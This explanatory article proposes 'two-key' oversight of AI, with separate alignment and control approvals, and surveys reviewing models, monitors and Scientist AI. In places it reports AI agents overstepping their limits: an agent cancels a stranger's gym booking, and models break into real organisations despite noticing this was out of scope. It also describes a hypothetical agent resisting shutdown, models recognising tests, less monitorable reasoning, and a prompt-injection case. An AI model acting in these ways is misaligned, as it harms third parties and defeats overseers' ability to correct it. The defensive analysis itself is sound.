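# Two-key oversight of AI: separate approvals for alignment and for control

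## Two-person rules, and why alignment and control are different problems

Under two-key oversight, an AI system's action or objective takes effect only after two separate keyholders approve it. A keyholder can be a person, a committee or another machine. One keyholder attests that the system is pursuing what the people it works for intend. The other attests that the system stays within set limits and that people can stop it, even if the first keyholder is wrong about its aims. The arrangement combines the two-person rule, an old safeguard in weapons and banking, with AI safety research's distinction between what a system is trying to do and what it is able to do.

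### The two-person rule in missile silos and banks

A two-person rule is a procedure that nobody can complete alone. The best-known example governs Minuteman missiles, the nuclear missiles that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. When a launch order reaches the two officers on duty in a launch control centre, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer has the key or combination to one lock only, so neither can open the safe alone.
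2. They take out a Sealed Authenticator, an envelope that contains a verification code, and compare it with the authorisation code in the order. Both must agree that the order is valid.
3. Each officer puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
4. The officers turn their keys at the same moment.
5. The crew of another launch control centre checks the code and turns its own two keys, and only then do the missiles launch.

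Air Force policy also requires both people to know the task. Each must be able to notice when the other makes a mistake or does something unauthorised, so someone who holds a key without understanding the procedure does not count as the second person.

Banks use the same idea, which they call maker–checker or the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction such as a wire transfer, and the software releases the money only after another employee, the checker, confirms it. Unlike the missile officers, who turn their keys together, the bank employees act one after the other and have different jobs, since one proposes and the other reviews. The rule makes embezzlement harder and catches honest errors such as an extra zero.

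Under both procedures, no one can act alone, and each person forms a separate judgement. Separate judgement is easier to lose, because a checker can confirm everything without assessing it. The software will accept those confirmations, but they provide no protection.

In both procedures, the two people also answer the same question. The missile officers each decide whether the order is authentic, but not whether the president, who alone can give it, was right to do so. The maker and the checker each decide whether the payment is correct. This duplication works well against a single dishonest or careless person, but less well against a deception that would fool anyone in that position, such as a forged order with the right code.

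Some proposals for AI follow this pattern. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a governance framework, requires "dual control" for high-impact actions, meaning that several qualified people must approve any action above a risk threshold. A rule with an alignment key and a control key differs because its two keyholders answer different questions.

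### The alignment problem and the control problem

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what it should. Definitions differ on whose wishes determine what it should pursue. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as the extent to which a system acts "in a way that the developer intended". They chose the developer over the user because companies that offer chatbots to the public generally limit what those chatbots will do for users.

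The control problem, in the narrow sense that matters for a control key, is how to keep a system within limits and correct it if it pursues the wrong thing. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists behaviours that would defeat such efforts, including resisting correction or shutdown, escaping from an operating environment, acquiring unauthorised resources, manipulating the training process and misrepresenting facts that bear on safety. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in these ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to.

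Each problem has a matching approval. The alignment key is the approval attesting that an objective or action is what the system's legitimate principals intend and would endorse, where a principal is a person or body the system acts for. The control key is the approval attesting that an action stays within authorised limits and that people can stop or undo it, whatever the system's motives. "Alignment key" and "control key" are descriptive labels, not established terms.

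Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up its website, and the agent proposes to delete an old customer database. The alignment keyholder has to judge whether the company would want the database gone. The control keyholder has to judge whether the agent has permission to delete it and whether a backup exists. If the company would want the deletion but there is no backup, the alignment keyholder should approve and the control keyholder should refuse. If there is a backup and the agent has permission, but the sales team still uses the data, the control keyholder should approve and the alignment keyholder should refuse.

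The control key also has to remain effective after the work begins. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a consent screen at the start of an agent's long task does not meet this requirement. People need to be able to withdraw permission partway through, and some component must be able to block the agent's next tool call.

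The literature does not use the terms "alignment" and "control" consistently. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) distinguishes training, which shapes what a model is likely to produce, from an outside mechanism that limits what an agent may do at the moment of action. This is close to the distinction between the two keys, but the paper uses "alignment" for both training and the outside mechanism, which it calls "execution-time AI alignment".

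### Bostrom's two families of methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to John Danaher's summary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom starts from principal–agent problems, which arise whenever one party does a job for another, has interests of its own and knows things the other does not. For example, a house buyer who hires someone to view properties cannot easily tell how many the agent visited.

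An advanced AI project contains two principal-agent problems. The sponsors have to make sure that the engineers build what the sponsors want, which is a familiar difficulty. The engineers then have to make sure that the AI does what they want, possibly after it has become more capable than they are. Bostrom calls this second problem "the control problem". His term therefore covers both alignment and control, which the two keys treat separately. He divides the possible answers into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do.

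| Family | Method | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Reduce the channels through which the AI receives information and acts |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its hardware, memory or data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Monitor its behaviour, abilities and internal processing, and shut it down if it crosses a line |
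| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down the goals or rules themselves |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it goals that concern only a narrow range of things |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Specify a way of working out what people value, and leave the working out to the AI |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a creature with good motives and make it more intelligent |

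The capability methods in this list follow *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, and the motivation methods follow the next set, *Superintelligence 14*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford about AI systems that only answer questions, used both terms before Bostrom did. Its keywords include "motivational control" and "capability control".

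Incentive methods fit the division badly, as Danaher noticed. Bostrom's main example is an AI whose final goal is to collect secret strings of numbers, which its developers hand over one at a time and will destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The next string is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can still obtain, the one after it 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating less than a 1% risk. On a scale where 1 is the most the AI can get, the next string alone makes cooperation worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Misbehaving yields at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 from that string and 0.01 from all the later ones, for a total of 0.9802. The AI therefore does better by cooperating if it expects good behaviour to earn it more than 1% of the later strings' total value.

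The scheme is capability control because the developers restrict the AI's surroundings. But it affects only an AI that cares about the strings, and giving the AI that goal is motivation selection. Under a two-key rule, a control keyholder who approved this scheme would be relying on a belief about the AI's motives, and the control key should not depend on such beliefs.

### Carlsmith's version: motivations and options

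Carlsmith's next essay in the series, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), draws a clearer distinction. Motivation control means shaping an AI's motivations in desirable ways, and option control means shaping its options. An incentive therefore counts as option control, because it changes what the AI can get by cooperating without changing its motivations.

Carlsmith pictures an AI comparing its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. He compares it to an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. Her choice depends on her chance of success and on four attitudes: how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion), and how content she is with her job.

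Carlsmith presents this as a diagram. A simplified way to write it is that theft makes sense to her when

pA − (1 − p)F − I > N

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the money to her, F the cost of failure, I the weight of her inhibitions and N the value of staying honest. Take invented figures: A = 100, F = 200, I = 10, N = 5 and p = 0.8. Theft is then worth 80 − 40 − 10 = 30, and she steals. If slightly better security lowers p to 0.75, theft is worth 15, and she still steals. If the security stays as it was but slightly stronger scruples raise I to 25, theft is again worth 15, and she steals. With both changes together it is worth 0, which is less than 5, and she stays honest.

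Carlsmith thinks much of the discussion of alignment has missed this point by concentrating on extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Ordinary life mostly depends on a mixture of good motives and safeguards. Societies reduce crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, without expecting either measure to be enough alone.

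The same formula shows why earlier writers focused on extreme cases. If an AI is so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways, p is close to 1, and how bad failure would be for the AI drops out of the formula. Its inhibitions matter less too, because it can probably find a route they don't rule out. The only remaining question is whether A exceeds N. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that a superintelligent AI, meaning one vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, could be in that position.

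Carlsmith breaks options down further in a later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. They depend on the AI's capabilities and on its environment, which includes both active oversight and fixed barriers, as a prison has both guards and bars. The main difficulty is that an advanced AI might find strategies that people could neither foresee nor recognise in progress. Carlsmith expects option control to be most useful for systems short of superintelligence. He thinks developers will probably also need a mature science of motivation control by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay in the series, the standard for that science is that an AI's motivations should keep it from going rogue even when doing so is a real option with some chance of success.

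A two-key rule uses Carlsmith's two categories but combines them differently. In his framework, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Under a two-key rule, the control keyholder must be satisfied that the limits on a system would hold whatever its motives, which is close to the extreme that Carlsmith thinks has had too much attention. One reason to accept this stricter standard is that if the control keyholder could approve loose limits because the system seems well-intentioned, both approvals would rest on the same judgement about its intentions, and one mistake would defeat both. The drawback is that an honest control keyholder may often have to refuse approval for very capable systems.

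### Two other meanings of "control"

Much writing on regulation contrasts control with oversight instead of with alignment. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how management researchers and AI researchers use the two words and found much confusion. They define control as what the people who build and run a system do before or during its operation, such as programming limits into a fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. In their definition, oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and includes accident reports, liability for harm and the right to appeal an automated decision.

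Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by some control. A team that attacks a system before release to find its flaws is doing oversight, but its findings change nothing until someone fixes or restricts the system. A control key needs this kind of control, so complete logs are not enough evidence for the keyholder, because they let the company discover a bad action but not stop it.

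Manheim and Homewood nevertheless use "control" more broadly than the two-key rule does. They include a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) and its training on human feedback, because both act before or during use. Under a two-key rule, training that makes a model unwilling to do harm is mainly evidence for the alignment keyholder. Manheim and Homewood note that such measures fail when a user retrains the model to remove the safety behaviour or reaches it by a route that allows a different prompt. The control keyholder should ask what would still restrain the system if that happened.

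People also use "control" for the question of who directs the system. Guest and his co-authors call one form of this the bad principal problem. If the party that an AI system serves wants to misuse it, then a better-aligned system does more harm. Their report tells a story about GPT-4 that shows how much depends on the choice of principal. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. A tester who tried the early version played the part of a radical who wanted to slow down AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Guest and colleagues comment that this version was in some sense more aligned, in that it served the user's wishes more fully. (They also note that no one has suggested OpenAI meant to release it.)

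Solving technical alignment leaves this question open. Carlsmith's definition of success requires that some people be able to obtain the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and he accepts that the definition would be met even if a totalitarian regime used the technology mainly for bad ends. The forum post *The Alignment Trap* goes further, arguing that methods for making AI obey are equally useful to anyone who wants to centralise power, and that researchers should therefore consider keeping some safety work private.

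The word "legitimate" in the definition of the alignment key is meant to address this problem. An alignment keyholder who asks only whether the system does what its operator wants will approve a system that faithfully obeys a criminal. To avoid this, the keyholder needs an independent account of who is entitled to instruct the system and within what limits, which neither testing the model nor restricting its permissions can provide.

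### The four combinations

An AI system can be aligned or misaligned, whether or not people have it under control. For example, a company might use an AI agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The agent is aligned if it tries to pay what the company owes and nothing else. The company has it under control if a separate payment system, which the agent cannot alter, caps each payment and the daily total, holds the money for 24 hours, and lets the treasurer cancel any transfer or switch the agent off.

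**Aligned and controlled.** A supplier sends a bill for €4,000 of paper. The agent checks that the paper arrived and orders the payment, the treasurer sees nothing wrong, and the payment goes out the next day. Both approvals are correct. These checks delay payments and sometimes block legitimate ones, such as a genuine invoice that exceeds the cap. They also don't prevent every harm. If a dishonest finance director both instructs the agent and sets the caps, the agent can follow his instructions and stay within its limits while sending him the company's money a little at a time.

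**Aligned but not controlled.** The company has dropped the caps and the holding period because the agent has proved reliable. A fraudster posing as a supplier writes to announce a new bank account. The agent, trying to pay the supplier, believes the letter and sends the fraudster €900,000, which nobody can recall. An alignment keyholder who had examined the agent's aims would have rightly approved them, but the company lacked protection against an honest mistake. Guest and colleagues see a related danger in alignment work in general, because it can create a false sense of security that leads people to skip precautions. One of their remedies is to keep the ability to change or reverse a deployment that turns out badly.

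**Misaligned but controlled.** During training the developers rewarded the agent for clearing its queue, and it now pays every invoice whether or not the goods arrived. The caps and the holding period work, and the treasurer can switch the agent off, so a control keyholder who checks all this will correctly approve each payment. The company can still lose money up to the daily cap until someone notices that the goods are missing. Tighter caps would reduce the loss but also make the agent less useful. *Superintelligence 13* raises the same difficulty on a larger scale: boxing and stunting may only hold back a powerful AI until somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one that overtakes it. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted system could still do valuable work or help to bring about a more stable situation.

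**Neither aligned nor controlled.** The agent's only goal is to clear its queue, no caps apply, and it has administrator rights over the payment system. When the treasurer decides to switch it off, it changes her password, because a shutdown would leave invoices unpaid. This is a small example of resistance to shutdown, which is on Carlsmith's list. Both keyholders should refuse approval, and the company is safe if either does.

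Some writers doubt that the alignment half is needed. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expects that people will simply reprogram AI systems whose decisions they dislike, and the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thinks Bostrom gave too little thought to cutting the power. The notes also report the economist Robin Hanson's view that shared institutions matter more than shared values, since people trust their neighbours without knowing what they value. These are reasonable points about catastrophe for a system like the invoice agent, where a switch may be enough to prevent one. They do not help with a misaligned agent that stays inside its caps, because nobody has a reason to use the switch until someone discovers that the agent's aims are wrong. For systems that can devise strategies people would not recognise, Carlsmith's argument is a reason not to rely on the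 switch at all.

The opposite argument, that a well-aligned system needs no separate control, is harder to dismiss. Principals want, among other things, to be able to change their minds. A fully aligned system would therefore accept correction and shutdown, which researchers call corrigibility, so alignment would seem to provide control too. But the keyholder never observes alignment directly and has to infer it from evidence, which can mislead. If the only reason to expect the system to stop on command is its good intentions, then one false approval, meaning a check that passes something it should have stopped, removes both protections. How much a separate control approval adds depends on how often the two checks fail on the same cases. It can add something only if the control keyholder has evidence that does not depend on the system's good intentions, such as proof that the system has no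 permission to touch its off switch.

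## The alignment key: checking what the system is trying to do

An alignment keyholder infers a system's aims from what the principals have asked for, what the system proposes to do, the reasons it gives and how it has behaved before. The keyholder may judge a single action, such as a payment, or an objective that the system will pursue for weeks.

### The procedure

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case from Australian press reports. A man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person who was first on the list, which moved its user to third place. He had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the other customer's place.

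Suppose that the agent had needed an alignment keyholder's approval before it sent the cancellation. The keyholder's task would have been to:

1. Read the specification, a written statement of what the principals want and what they forbid. For the gym user it might be "get me into the class by any means the gym offers its customers".
2. Examine the proposed action in the form in which it will run, here a command that cancels a stranger's reservation.
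3. Read the agent's stated reasons, if there are any, and treat them as claims to verify.
4. Look up the results of behavioural tests and audits. An agent with a record of taking shortcuts deserves closer attention.
5. Ask whether the principals intend this action, and whether they would endorse its foreseeable effects.
6. Approve the action, refuse it, or send it to a person who can consult the principals.

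Step 5 contains two questions because the answers can differ. The man wanted to move up the list, so a keyholder who considered only his goal might have approved the cancellation and missed the reason to refuse it, which was its effect on somebody else.

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a shorter version of this procedure. A reviewing model receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and it answers "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The computer carries out only allowed actions. If an action isn't allowed, the agent receives a brief explanation and proposes something else. The "unrelated" category is useful because an action can be harmless and still have nothing to do with what the user asked for. However, the reviewing model cannot refer a case to a person, so it has to guess what an ambiguous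 instruction means.

### Why the check needs a specification

Without a specification, the keyholder has nothing to compare the action with. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes a news story containing a hidden instruction to AI assistants. The assistant reads it and adds advice to a draft telling the client to wire money to the attacker's account. A busy manager sends the email. The firm has logs of the assistant's reasoning, the assistant uses only its permitted email tool, and a later review catches the problem. However, nobody has written down that the assistant may use news stories for summaries but not for recommendations to clients.

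The example is a little too convenient, since a firm that had not foreseen this attack is unlikely to have written that exact rule. A broader rule, such as "take instructions only from the manager", would have covered it. Kumar and Jha also go too far when they blame a missing specification for models that behave differently in tests and in real use. A written requirement to behave consistently would tell a keyholder to look for such differences but would not help anyone detect them.

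Some experimental evidence supports their main point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic tried a version that was given the agent's commands but not the user's messages. Of the versions compared, it let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because it could recognise a dangerous command but couldn't tell whether anybody wanted it, it was more like a control keyholder than an alignment keyholder.

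A user's messages usually don't fully specify what the user wants. One Anthropic employee asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's reviewing model would block this deletion, because it treats whatever the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, recommends a similar rule for safety goals, under which an action is blocked if it is too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation of them. Both rules protect against convenient misreadings. They also produce more false refusals, in which a check stops something it should have passed, and these become more common as instructions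 get vaguer.

The specification must also come from people entitled to write it. In Lu and Bengio's design, people define the goals, the authorised boundaries, the harms they will not accept, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. A keyholder can check an action against these but should not be able to change them.

### Human reviewers

A human reviewer may be the principal, who knows things that no specification contains. The gym user, for example, could have rejected the cancellation at a glance. People can also call each other, notice that a request is odd and take responsibility for the answer.

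The main limitation of human review is volume. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of automated code review at OpenAI, that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. People also stop paying attention. Anthropic commissioned a study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers each worked with the coding agent and answered its permission requests. The study replaced one request in every session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

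Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so people protecting something they care about might do better. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the study is a better test of attention than of judgement about what a principal wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Separate reviewing models

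Herd made an early proposal for a reviewing model in *Internal independent review for language model agent*. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to make plans and carries them out with tools. Herd suggests sending each important plan to a new copy of the model that has not seen the conversation that produced the plan. This copy answers scripted questions about how likely the plan is to achieve the agent's goals, how it could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further copies estimate the odds of each bad outcome, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If the possible consequences are too severe and too likely, the program requests a new plan or a human decision.

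The fresh start matters because agents often go wrong gradually. Over a long chain of reasoning, a model may reason its way to a bad goal, follow an instruction hidden in a web page, or start acting like a villain from the fiction in its training data. A new copy inherits only what the plan's description carries over from this, but it shares any flaw from training, and similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

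Herd expects developers to adopt such reviews because they already want to know whether a plan will work, and asking about safety at the same time takes little extra effort. He thinks the reviews help with alignment only if the agent has alignment goals to review against, and he does not consider the reviews reliable enough on their own for an agent that runs unsupervised. He also expects developers to feel pressure to weaken a reviewer that rejects too many plans.

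Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use separate reviewing models for their coding agents. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a second agent can take the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the second agent decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. It does not review what Codex does within the sandbox.

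Anthropic's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer that, for example, the user has already agreed. When Anthropic left in the explanations and the outputs of the agent's tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than its user authorised. This is a reason to divide the evidence between two reviewers. One can judge the action without the agent's explanations, while the other can read the agent's reasoning and may catch a harmless-looking action with a bad purpose.

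The reviewing model works in two stages. A fast filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and lets through 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked, which reduces false refusals to 0.4% but raises false approvals to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, which is the question that belongs to the alignment key. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the repository's history.

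The 17% is more serious because the agent can try again after a refusal. The session goes to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, an agent that made up to three of them would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting one approved. In practice, an agent usually finds a safer route after a refusal, so the 43% applies only to one that keeps pursuing a dangerous aim in different ways.

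### Scientist AI: a reviewer without goals

The reviewing models at OpenAI and Anthropic are ordinary language models, which may have acquired unwanted goals of their own. Bengio and his co-authors propose a reviewer that has none. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the available evidence. A separate program receives the goal, makes plans and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause specified harms, and a fixed rule determines what happens next based on that estimate.

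Lu and Bengio give the example of a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new flaw. The surrounding system compares the estimates with thresholds that people have set. It then installs the patch, asks for further checks or human approval, or withholds the patch and falls back on something safer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures for keeping goals out of the Predictor. The first is to record claims in the training data as claims. If a company says its product is safe, the data states that the company said so on a certain date. The Predictor then has to explain why people say what they say, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue their text and may pick up their motives. The second measure is never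 to reward a prediction during training for its effects on the world, so the Predictor has no incentive to steer people towards an outcome.

The blocking rule compares acting with not acting. Let p₁ be the estimated probability of harm if the action goes ahead and p₀ the probability if the system abstains. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The system blocks the action when

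ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

where α is the threshold. Suppose α is 1. An action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3, and the system blocks it. An action that raises the risk from 20% to 25% scores about 0.3 and goes ahead, although it adds five percentage points and the first action adds less than one.

The 2025 version of the rule limited the estimated risk itself. A limit of 5% would reverse both decisions, approving the first action and blocking the second. The advantage of the newer rule is that it doesn't count danger that exists anyway against an action. In an emergency, doing nothing may be nearly as risky as acting. Its weakness is that it permits large absolute increases in risk when the situation is already bad, so whoever sets α needs to know how the rule will behave both when the existing risk is low and when it is high.

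*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives some idea of how much the threshold matters. Its toy experiments tested several guardrails, each over 10,000 simulated episodes, that rejected actions whose estimated risk of harm exceeded a chosen threshold. A guardrail that averaged the predictions of competing theories prevented every death of the simulated agent when the threshold was low, but the agent died frequently when the threshold was higher. Another guardrail, which used the most pessimistic of several plausible theories, tended to overestimate harm and so remained safer at higher thresholds.

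Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of fit to the training objective, counting all possible Predictors before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the theorem does not provide real ones. The paper argues that both numbers are small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

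The bound does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or questions that an attacker has written to mislead the Predictor, all of which would worry an alignment keyholder. The paper gives requirements for converting the training data but no finished algorithm. An estimate of harm is also not enough for the keyholder, because a harmless action may still be one that nobody wanted. Another reviewer would have to compare the action with the specification.

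### The acting system's own refusals

Developers also train AI systems to refuse harmful requests. One method is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Herd discusses in a later post, *System 2 alignment*. The model first learns from examples of reasoning that refer to a written safety specification. OpenAI then rewards it for answers that another model judges to comply with the specification. Given a doubtful request, the trained model reasons about whether the rules allow it to answer. Herd finds OpenAI's tests fairly convincing for the method's purpose of refusing certain requests.

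These refusals are useful, but they are not an independent check. The training that gave a system a bad aim also shaped its willingness to refuse, and a hidden instruction that corrupts its plan can also corrupt its judgement of that plan. *System 2 alignment* compares this with asking people whether they really want to do what they are planning. They usually say yes, because wanting to do it is why they planned it. Kumar and Jha add that rules trained into a model leave no separate document that people can audit, revise or compare with an earlier version. A company may publish the rules it used in training, but the model may have learned something different.

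In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Lu and Bengio report that an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one reached the same conclusion and stopped. Before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, one of them noted in its reasoning that such a break-in was outside the intended scope. It decided to continue because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same.

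The older Claude model and the OpenAI agent both had the information they needed to refuse, but what they did with it depended on their dispositions. An alignment keyholder is trying to assess those dispositions, so someone other than the AI has to make the decision.

### What tests and stated reasons can establish

Carlsmith points out that no behavioural test, however well designed, can safely check whether a system would turn down a real opportunity to seize power, because the test would have to offer it one. Testers have to observe the system where mistakes are harmless and infer how it would behave where they are not. He does not think this is hopeless, since people are rightly confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also test an AI system in far more situations than they could test a person, changing one detail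 at a time. But they may not be able to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, and a system with something to hide has a reason to behave well while they are watching.

The last problem arises from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with publicly available weights and found that all of them distinguished internally between tests and real use. This finding alone does not invalidate the tests, because a model may not act on the distinction. But a good result may mean either that the model is aligned or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment, considering the results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. An alignment keyholder in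 that position has no basis for approval, even if every recorded answer was good. The problem will probably grow, since evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size.

Stated reasons are also becoming less informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra otherwise did better on alignment tests, which companies also use when deciding what to release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If monitors that read the chain of thought raised some of those flags, the drop could partly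 reflect less revealing reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Some outside experts are more worried that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until nobody can follow how a model reasons (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

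An agent's stated reasons give the keyholder better grounds for refusing approval than for granting it. A written plan to deceive the user is strong evidence against the agent, but an agent can easily give an innocent explanation whether or not it is true. Likewise, an audit that finds misalignment is stronger evidence than one that finds none, which is why an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends many largely independent ways of catching early signs of misalignment.

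### The objection that the reviewer will be too weak

A reviewing model may be safer than the system it reviews because it is smaller or more restricted, but these qualities can also make it less capable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this creates a dilemma for Scientist AI. A weaker reviewer can miss harmful behaviour that a stronger system disguises. An equally capable reviewer would itself have to be aligned, and anyone who could build one would have little reason to use the untrusted system. Ball and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible models no efficient outside filter can block every harmful request. They acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, so the result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that filters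 fail on the models people use.

*The second system problem*, by the blogger dynomight, argues less formally that an AI built to protect humanity from other AIs would lose to a rival if the measures that made it safe also made it slower or less intelligent. This argument is about open competition. A keyholder has an easier job because the system cannot act without its approval, and it can refuse anything it does not understand. A reviewer less capable than the system can therefore still be safe, if it recognises when it does not understand a proposal. But a very capable system may produce many good proposals that its reviewer cannot understand, and refusing them all would remove most of the reason for having the system.

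Bengio and colleagues dispute the assumption that safety reduces capability. In their design, the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also make sustained deception difficult, so accuracy and safety should improve together. If they are right, the first half of the dilemma is much weaker. The second half remains, and they in effect accept it. They would build the planning program around the Predictor too and do without the untrusted agent. The planner and the reviewer would then rely on the same model, so an error in it could affect both.

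Herd uses reviewers that are as capable as the agent and outnumber it. A harmful plan would have to get past several fresh copies of the same model, each looking for a different kind of failure. This works best against an agent that has gone wrong during a task, and is less convincing if training gave every copy the same bad aim.

The available evidence suggests that a reviewer can be useful without being as capable as the agent. Anthropic ran its reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not its most capable model at the time, and in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged consent. Reviewers can also get better at catching deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate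 across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

None of these tests involved a system that was much more capable than its reviewer and was trying to make a harmful plan look like what its principals wanted. Sending difficult cases to a person would help against such a system only if the person understood the plan better than the reviewing model did. Otherwise, the reviewer can refuse approval or require the system to divide its plan into steps small enough to check, but steps that each look harmless could still add up to something harmful.

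## The control key: checking what the system is able to do

A control keyholder has to allow for the possibility that the system has bad motives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents obtain permission to act, starts from the milder assumption that language models are unreliable judges of what they may do. This leads to the same procedure, in which a model's decision to use a tool is only a proposal, and something outside the model has to decide whether it goes ahead.

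Suppose a retailer's operations manager asks an agent to reduce the cost of storing old orders. The agent proposes to delete 2.1 million order records that are more than seven years old. The control keyholder asks:

1. Does the agent have the authority to delete these records?
2. What else would the deletion affect?
3. Could the company get the records back?
4. Could someone stop the deletion halfway?

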